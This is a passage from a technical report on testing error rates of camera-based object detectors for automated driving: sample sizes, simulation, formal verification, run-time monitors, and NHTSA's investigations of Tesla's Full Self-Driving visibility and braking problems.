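|---|---|---|
| Applicable or not applicable | 168 | 5 |
| Not determined, or no threshold chosen | 72 | 235 |

When errors were counted by frame, many of the moves of a threshold to a new condition broke the limit. With a 1 percent limit, one threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions of the data. Two changes of distance also caused failures, one in a single division and the other in three. With a 10 percent limit, moves to far distance or into rain failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one measure of uncertainty. The opposite moves, to near distance or clear weather, passed in all five.

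When each recording counted as one unit, the tests produced only five clear verdicts. All five were "applicable" and came from nuScenes at the 10 percent limit. Neither dataset was large enough for a 1 percent limit, which requires at least 299 units to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. KITTI had 45 drives for validation, and nuScenes had 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The rain test had only 9 to 12 scenes in each part.

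Patel and Jung added the count by recording after they had set the limits, but it is the more trustworthy one, because frames from the same recording are not independent. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent units a group of similar frames is worth:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A 20-second nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames. Together they carry about as much information as two independent frames if ρ is 0.5, or eight if ρ is 0.1. Counting each scene as a single independent unit may therefore be too cautious, but it may also overstate the amount of independent data, because some scenes come from the same vehicle on the same day. Patel and Jung leave measuring this dependence to future work.

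### Meeting the limit by rejecting cars

When a threshold moved to a new condition still met the 1 percent limit, it kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the new condition itself did little better, keeping a median of at most 33 percent. Most of the loss therefore comes from the strict limit rather than from moving the threshold.

Under the scoring rule, a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a threshold that rejects everything meets any limit. But when a threshold rejects a correct detection, the planner never receives that car. On nuScenes, the detections that passed the vote among the four networks covered only 39.8 percent of the labelled cars. Keeping 29 percent of those detections would leave about 12 percent of the labelled cars covered. The nuScenes networks had trained for only half the usual time, so a finished product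 would probably do better.

Patel and Jung therefore recommend also setting a limit on missed objects and testing it in the same conditions. Without this second limit, a supplier could report a false-detection rate below 1 percent for a detector that misses most cars.

### Why a common accuracy measure missed the change in rain

Researchers often judge uncertainty measures by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows four of the moves that broke a limit when counted by frame.

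| Move | AUROC, before and after | Share of all detections that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUROC rose slightly even though the error rate nearly doubled. AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones, not how many wrong ones there are. Suppose the threshold accepts wrong detections 0.28 times as often as correct ones, in both clear weather and rain. The share of accepted detections that are wrong is then:

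- in clear weather, (33 × 0.28) / (33 × 0.28 + 67) = 12 percent
- in rain, (42 × 0.28) / (42 × 0.28 + 58) = 17 percent

These figures match the shares that Patel and Jung measured over all accepted detections. The limit applies to the average per frame, which rose more, from 9 to 17 percent, because the wrong detections were also spread differently across the frames. The rainy scenes came from different places with different traffic, so rain itself may not have caused the change.

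The uncertainty values shifted between nuScenes and KITTI. The same threshold accepted 8 percent of the wrong detections on nuScenes but about 25 percent on KITTI, even though the KITTI detector separated correct detections from wrong ones much better. A high AUROC therefore doesn't remove the need to measure the error rate at the threshold in use.

### Recording more of the rare conditions

If one drive in 1,000 takes place in fog at dawn or dusk, a team that records ordinary traffic needs about 368,000 drives to collect 368 in that condition. The team needs far fewer drives if it sends cars out when fog is forecast for dawn or dusk. These drives are then overrepresented in the data, so the team has to weight each condition by its real frequency, using the averaging formula described earlier, before calculating an overall error rate.

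Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, developed a method that shows where such targeted recording is needed. They ran YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on the BDD100K driving dataset and calculated its recall for people in each combination of weather and time of day.

| Condition | People | Detected | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
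| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The detector found 5 of the 22 people in the fog, or 23 percent. The estimated recall is 25 percent because the method adds two imaginary people, one found and one missed, to keep a handful of cases from producing an extreme result. If the detector misses the only truck on a foggy night, the estimated recall for trucks in that condition is 33 percent instead of zero.

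If the 22 people were independent samples, the detector's true recall in fog would probably be between 8 and 45 percent. That range is too wide to give a precise estimate of recall, but it is enough to show that the detector misses far more than 10 percent of people in fog. A small sample can therefore show that a component breaks a limit, even when a sample of that size would be too small to show that a component meets one. The range is probably wider than 8 to 45 percent, though, because Herd and colleagues count each person separately and several of the 22 may appear in the same image.

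The method separates conditions where recall is known to be too low, which need a better model, from those where it is uncertain, which need more tests. Targeted recording gives biased results if the drives are too similar. For example, if a team records all its fog data on one test track, the results may not apply to fog elsewhere.

### What simulation can add

Simulation can quickly reveal a weakness in conditions missing from the recorded data. The simplest method is to use a program to add the condition to real images. Sahu and Carlan did this for a network that recognises stop signs. Its test images had no snow, and adding artificial snow raised its miss rate from 3.3 to 32.6 percent. Their second network marks railway tracks in images. Its test data had sun, rain and cloud but no fog, and adding artificial fog lowered its overlap score from 57.7 to 43.9 percent.

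These results justify recording real snow and fog, but they do not measure the error rate in either. Sahu and Carlan also constructed images to trigger combinations of neuron activity that the test data had never produced. The network missed 98.3 percent of the signs in these images, though a camera may never produce similar images.

A simulator can generate thousands of independent drives, which would give a very precise error rate for simulated rain. Using it as evidence about real rain requires another step:

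real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + share of drives that go wrong in reality but not in simulation

A team can measure the last term by recreating real drives in the simulator and comparing the results. To show that it is below 1 percent, the team needs at least 368 real drives in the condition, as many as it would need to test the 1 percent limit directly. Simulation therefore reduces the number of real drives needed only if the team can argue that a comparison in one condition also holds in others. That assumption is risky, because better detection in artificial fog did not carry over to real fog in Mohamed and Huang's study.

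Simulation is probably most useful for comparing otherwise identical scenes and for finding which drives are worth recording. It can also reproduce encounters too dangerous to stage.

### What mathematical proofs can add

A test checks individual images, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every image that differs from a given one by no more than a small amount. Software called a verifier replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of values each neuron can take. For example, if a neuron calculates 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the final ranges show that the correct answer always gets the highest score, the proof is complete. If the ranges are too wide to decide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each one.

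*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on these tools' progress. The table shows results for three of the competition's image classifiers, all trained to make such proofs easier. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Largest change to each pixel value | Correct on the original image | Correct, with proof for all such changes |
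|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The tolerated changes are tiny, and models that resist larger ones are much less accurate on ordinary images. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, the competition's best verifier left about 5 percent of 60,000 cases undecided.

Object detection is even harder. The competition's example is a simplified version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The proof must show that at least one box still identifies the object after any permitted change to the image. Another example covers camera movement, with shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than a car's camera vibrates.

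The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, though the winner gave only one such answer while solving 3,164 cases. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a borderline answer can change from one machine to another.

A proof can rule out failures caused by slight noise added to a tested image, but a proof about one image of a pedestrian in glare doesn't cover another pedestrian in glare. Proofs therefore cannot replace testing on separate drives. A team that proves its detector's answers on images from ten drives still has only ten independent units.

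Another kind of proof covers the whole system. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first measure how often the perception component is wrong by various amounts, and put a confidence interval around each frequency. A program then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe outcome for any frequencies within those intervals. For a new environment, they collect more data and estimate the probability that the frequencies there still fall within the intervals. The result might be 95 percent confidence that the system is safe in at least 99 percent of runs.

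Like Patel and Jung's test, this addresses the problem that a guarantee obtained in one environment may not hold in another. But the case studies are only a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill. Peper and colleagues also recommend summarising the confidence by its median over all the states the system can be in, because some states have very little data. This could be dangerous for a road vehicle, because the median can be high even when states with low sun fit badly. Their formal guarantee applies to a more cautious version.

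### Mistakes that make a test too optimistic

If the training and test data contain near-identical frames, a network can score well by memorizing them. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 gives consecutive frames split between training and test data as an example of a lack of independence. Dividing frames at random causes the same problem between the data used to choose a threshold and the data used to test it. When Patel and Jung divided their nuScenes data by frame, thresholds tested in their own condition never broke the limit in 112 outcomes. When they divided it by recording but still counted frames, 5 of 113 did. Both results are within the range expected by chance, but the first test partly used scenes that had also been used to choose the thresholds. The safest division separates days, places and vehicles as well as recordings.

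Using the same test set repeatedly gives a component that exceeds the error limit several chances to pass. If a team tests 20 versions with error rates just above the limit, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40 percent. The real chance may be lower because the versions resemble each other, but it may also be higher if the team uses the errors from each test to improve the next version. The team should tune on other data, keep the final test set locked, and record every use of it. Dividing the same recordings at random in several ways does not help. Patel and Jung point out that agreement across their five divisions shows only that the result does not depend on how they divided the data.

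Testing many conditions at once creates a similar problem. If 40 conditions all have error rates just above the limit, a δ of 0.025 means that on average one of them will pass by luck. Patel and Jung advise dividing δ by the number of verdicts that the safety argument relies on. For 40 conditions and a 1 percent limit, this raises the minimum from 368 to 735 units per condition. The correction matters most when a team keeps the conditions that passed and excludes the rest from the operational design domain. If the team releases the component only when every condition passes, the chance of releasing it with a condition above the limit is at most 2.5 percent even without the correction, however many conditions are tested.

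Wrong labels can hide real errors or create false ones. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians in dim light. Annotators overlook 20 of them, and the detector misses the same 20 plus 5 others. The measured miss rate is 5 / 980, or 0.5 percent, while the true rate is 2.5 percent. More data labelled the same way would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Missing labels can also cause correct detections to be counted as false alarms. In one check on KITTI, Patel and Jung found 1,536 detections counted as wrong that barely overlapped any labelled object, but they did not measure how many were real cars.

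The labels for the conditions can also be wrong. Patel and Jung classed a nuScenes scene as rainy if its description contained the word "rain", which does not separate falling rain from a wet road. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved detections from clear days into rarer conditions and found that this made the estimates too favourable, most visibly where there were few real data. Moving 42 of their 4,242 people from clear days, 27 of them detected, into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the measured recall for that condition from 23 to 50 percent.

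## Deciding on release and checking the limit in use

For each condition, the test on separate drives can show that the component meets its error limit, that it exceeds the limit, or that there is too little data to tell. The table shows what might follow from each result for a hypothetical pedestrian detector that is allowed to fail in at most 1 percent of encounters. Each encounter comes from a different drive.

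| | Clear daylight | Low sun on a wet road | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters tested | 1,000 | 400 | 90 |
| Failures | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1–0.9% | 1.9–5.8% | 0–4.0% |
| Verdict | Limit met | Limit not met | Undecided |
| Decision | Release | Exclude from the domain and retrain | Exclude for now and record at least 278 more encounters |
| Message to the vehicle's developers | Limit holds for this software, camera and threshold | Detector needs a monitor, another sensor or a lower speed here | Failure rate unknown; do not rely on the detector |

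Fog has the best score in the table, but its 90 encounters are too few to rule out a failure rate of 4 percent. The team needs at least 368 encounters without a failure. It can count the first 90 toward that total, because a sample that small could not have passed even with no failures. If the team plans to test again after each new batch, it should fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the accepted chance of a wrong pass among them. With two attempts, a pass without failures takes 437 encounters instead of 368.

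When the detector meets the limit, the team records the software version, the camera, the confidence threshold, the definition of the condition and the number of drives. The result applies only to that combination.

Engineers have more options for the failures in low sun. Lowering the confidence threshold is the easiest, but it helps only where the detector proposed a box and the software discarded it. If that happened in 11 of the 14 failures, a lower threshold would leave three failures in 400, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.2 percent. False alarms would also rise in every condition. Retraining can help with the remaining failures, but once engineers have studied the 14 failures, they can no longer use those drives for the final test and need fresh ones for the new version. Outside the component, they can add a second sensor or lower the speed, which gives the detector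 more images of each pedestrian and so allows a looser limit.

The perception team often cannot choose among these alone, because other people decide on speed and sensors. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to specify an AI system's limitations over its input space and pass them on to the people developing the surrounding system, according to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) from BSI, the British standards body. A detector that meets its requirements for only some inputs is therefore still usable, as long as the team reports which inputs those are. The bottom row of the table gives this information, which an average over all three conditions would not.

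### Knowing when the car has left its domain

Excluding low sun on wet roads from the operational design domain helps only if the car can recognise those conditions. Otherwise, the car will keep driving with a detector its makers know is inadequate there.

Some limits are easier to check than others. A car can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time and its own position and heading, but it has to perceive fog or dust. Software that makes these checks while the car is driving is called a run-time monitor.

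A monitor cannot measure the miss rate directly, because it would have to know about any pedestrian the detector missed. Schubert, Loba and colleagues propose substitutes such as the network's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed (*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, 2026). Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues sort published monitoring methods by what they examine (*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, 2024).

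| What the monitor uses | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image | Compares noise and lighting with normal images, or compresses and rebuilds the image and measures what was lost | Takes no account of what this particular detector finds hard |
| The detector's internal values | Compares them with patterns recorded in training | Results vary with the dataset and the layer of the network |
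| The detector's scores | Rejects detections with low or unusual scores | Catches unfamiliar images better than actual errors |
| A reject option inside the network | Trains the network to decline uncertain cases | Any change means retraining the whole network |

Image monitors are suited to detecting lens defects, water drops and changes in light or weather. Ferreira and colleagues recommend them where the domain has clear boundaries and the detector is reliable inside it. They also warn against equating unfamiliar images with errors. A detector may work well on an unusual street and fail on an ordinary one, so a monitor's score should depend on how many wrong outputs it catches. In an earlier study, Ferreira and others re-tested several methods and got much worse results than the original papers reported.

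Another approach is to check the component's output against fixed rules. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) turns safety requirements into formal specifications, checks whether the output meets them during operation, and logs each result. For example, one rule might be that a pedestrian 20 metres ahead cannot vanish between two images. This would catch the system losing track of a pedestrian it had already detected, but not a pedestrian the detector never reported.

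Most of these monitors miss optical illusions. The image of a painted wall or a hard-edged fence shadow is sharp and well lit, so a monitor that looks for degraded images will not flag it, and the detector's confidence may also be high. Detecting the illusion requires other information, such as the distance measured from a second viewpoint or by another sensor. Most camera systems therefore cannot enforce a rule that excludes "misleading shadows" from the domain, although a team could exclude the hours of low sun, when long shadows are common.

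#### How good the monitor has to be

With a monitor, a dangerous failure requires two things to go wrong:

dangerous failure rate = P(detector fails) × P(monitor gives no timely warning, if the detector fails)

In the low-sun example, the detector failed in 3.5 percent of encounters and may fail in as many as 5.8 percent. To bring the higher figure under 1 percent, the monitor has to catch 83 percent of the detector's failures. This catch rate has to be measured on those failures, not on all the low-sun scenes the monitor could recognise, because the glare that hides a pedestrian may also confuse the monitor.

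Testing the monitor alone makes poor use of the data. If it caught all 14 failures, the team could conclude only that it catches at least 77 percent, because the sample is so small. But if the team tests the detector and monitor together, the same result counts as no dangerous failures in 400 encounters, and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures is 0.92 percent. The pair passes, as long as nobody used those drives to tune the monitor. A monitor that warned all the time would also pass this test, so the team has to count false warnings too.

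The warning has to come early enough for the driver to take over safely. Suppose a monitor takes a second to recognise fog and half a second to alert the driver, who needs another 2.5 seconds to take over. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 120 metres in those four seconds with a detector that may not be working. If the car slows down automatically as soon as the monitor detects a possible problem, it travels less far in that time.

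### The Tesla visibility investigation

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving focuses on a monitor of this kind. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it developed software to detect degraded camera images and warn the driver, who must supervise the system at all times. NHTSA defines the alleged defect as this software's failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Failing to detect a car in glare is part of the problem, but the case depends on whether the software warns the driver in time.

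NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The conditions included glare, fog and dust, and the monitor's warnings came too late or not at all.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is a weak result for a repair, since the update would probably not have changed the other six. But the sample includes only cases in which the old monitor had failed, so the result is not an estimate of how often the new one works.

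There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, the agency put 24 questions to Tesla. Several ask for the evidence that a decision table needs:

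- the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare and dust
- the monitor's correct and false warnings, its misses and its threshold
- the distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from the first appearance of fog or glare to its recognition, and from there to the warning
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all

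NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A monitor that detects glare in time helps little if the driver misses the warning.

The request covers monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. It does not cover mileage by visibility, and NHTSA would need the mileage driven in glare to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

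Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on individual crashes, past modifications and false braking. NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a closure by early December 2026. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis is historically the agency's last step before it closes a case or presses for a recall, and that the agency typically completes one within 18 months, which would be September 2027.

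*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds to the record of such crashes, but the federal files are partly redacted. Outsiders cannot assign these crashes to a failure mode without knowing the cause.

### The unexpected-braking inquiry

NHTSA announced the end of its inquiry into false alarms on the day it sent Tesla those questions, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The inquiry began in February 2022 and covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in the inquiry's first weeks. Incident reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with three more in 2026 before the agency closed the inquiry on 29 June.

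NHTSA closed the case, citing the low hazard shown in the complaints. The cars slowed suddenly but stayed in their lanes, did not stop completely, and kept enough distance from the traffic behind to avoid a collision. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

Of the two cases, this one gives more reason to hope that software can repair perception. In some of Tesla's data, the problem coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and reports of it dwindled even though radar was not restored. But complaints are a poor measure of a false-alarm rate. NHTSA notes that they rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, and they may also have fallen because drivers lost interest. Drivers also notice false braking at once, but may not notice that the system has missed a vehicle until there is a crash.

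Making a car brake less readily for shadows can also make it slower to brake for real obstacles. No published evidence shows that the repair had this effect at Tesla, but in its July letter NHTSA asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether misses increased as a result.

Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two newer crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. If false alarms stopped the cars, such alarms are more hazardous than the complaints suggested. But Tesla redacted the reasons, and a fault or a driver's action could also explain the stops.

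### More training or more sensors

Tesla maintains that cameras are sufficient, given enough data. In a post quoted in NHTSA's letter, the company said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so that the system can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". When another user wrote that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that an improvement in how it uses the camera signal, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

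The argument from fleet size has some merit. At half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, Tesla's fleet drives about 206 million miles a day, enough to encounter a one-in-100-million-mile event about twice a day. But Tesla has to find those events before it can train on them, and it told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify even its cars' crashes.

Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, takes the opposite view, that "a camera-only system has inherent vulnerability to visibility degradation". Its example is condensation between the lens and its cover, a hardware problem that it says no software update can fully solve. The BMW framework includes a different argument, that when three kinds of sensor vote, each can be allowed to fail far more often than a single sensor could, as long as they fail independently.

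Extra sensors do not fully solve the problem either, because radar and lidar also have weaknesses, some of which they share with cameras. But lidar can show that something solid is in the way even when no network can identify it. The claim by Ferreira and colleagues that a backup sensor does not fix errors caused by unusual objects, such as an overturned lorry, therefore seems too strong for lidar.

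How much perception can be improved depends largely on what remains in the camera signal. If glare drives the sensor to its maximum reading, the detail there is lost, and neither training nor better processing can recover it. If the sensor records the detail but ordinary processing discards it, working from the raw signal could recover it. In fog, distant objects lose contrast before their light reaches the lens, so a better network can extend the detection distance only by a limited amount.

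A camera-only car could still be safe in fog if it drove slowly enough. If it detects obstacles at 40 metres, starts braking after half a second and slows at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from 16 metres per second (36 mph), travelling 8 metres during the delay and 32 while braking. The dispute is then partly about how slow a ride customers will accept. The car still needs a monitor that judges visibility correctly.

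A direct comparison would largely settle whether more training is enough or the car needs extra sensors. Cars would record drives in glare, fog and dust with cameras, radar and lidar all running at once. Engineers would train one detector on the camera data alone and another on data from all the sensors, with equal effort, and measure both detectors' misses and false alarms on separate drives. They would repeat this with growing amounts of training data. If the camera-only detector met the error limits, more training would be enough. If its miss rate levelled off above the limit while the other detector passed, the car would need the extra sensors or a narrower operating domain.

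Tesla probably holds some of this evidence, because it sold cars with radar before it began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests in poor visibility from before and after the change, and for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is not evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold marked material from a presentation on photon counting.

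Supporters of extra sensors can point to Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Electrek (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study that found the taxis had significantly lower crash rates than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is good evidence that a system with several sensors can drive safely, but it does not show how much the extra sensors contribute, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its software, its maps and where it operates.

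### What to test again after an update

An update can invalidate evidence well beyond the condition it was meant to improve, so the tests the team has to repeat depend on what it changed.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Network retrained | Misses and false alarms in every listed condition, and the detector and monitor together |
| Confidence threshold or number of detections required | Misses and false alarms in every condition |
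| Camera, lens or image processing | Everything, including the monitor's own threshold |
| Monitor | Detector failures without a timely warning, and false warnings |
| Warning to the driver | How many drivers respond, and how fast |
| Domain extended | The added conditions, and the overall rate with the new mix of driving |

After retraining, a monitor that compares the network's internal values with recorded patterns needs new recordings, because the old ones came from the previous network. Even a monitor that uses only the image may no longer be adequate if the retrained network fails in different scenes.

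A change to the camera signal, such as Tesla's photon counting, can affect both the detector and the monitor, because both may have learned from images processed in the old way. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds for photon counting, which hardware can use it and how its performance differs between versions. In a fleet with several generations of cameras and computers, a pass on the newest is weak evidence about the oldest, as the different results of two Teslas at a printed wall suggest.

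Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and NHTSA has asked for the definition. In software, the word usually means that something that used to work has stopped working. As with any repair, regressions have to be counted separately for each condition.

The team also needs to know which version each car has. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, nearly two years after Tesla began work on the improved monitor, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released it or which vehicles had received it. Without that information, nobody can compare crashes before and after the update. NHTSA has therefore asked for both the fall in the crash rate that Tesla expected from each change and the fall that followed.

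Checks continue after release because traffic, roads and cameras change even when the software does not. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 includes processes for monitoring an AI system's performance throughout its life. Abbaspour and colleagues list weaknesses found in operation among the sources for new safety requirements.

For the invented detector, the team could draw 1,000 daylight encounters at random from customers' drives each quarter and have people label them. If the detector meets its 1 percent limit, they should find about ten failures or fewer. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, only about one check in 70 would turn up 18 or more, so that many failures would be reason to restrict the system while engineers look for the cause. The sample has to be random because a search through logged alarms would miss the pedestrians that the car never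 detected. The team also has to check each condition separately, which requires a way to identify drives with glare or fog.
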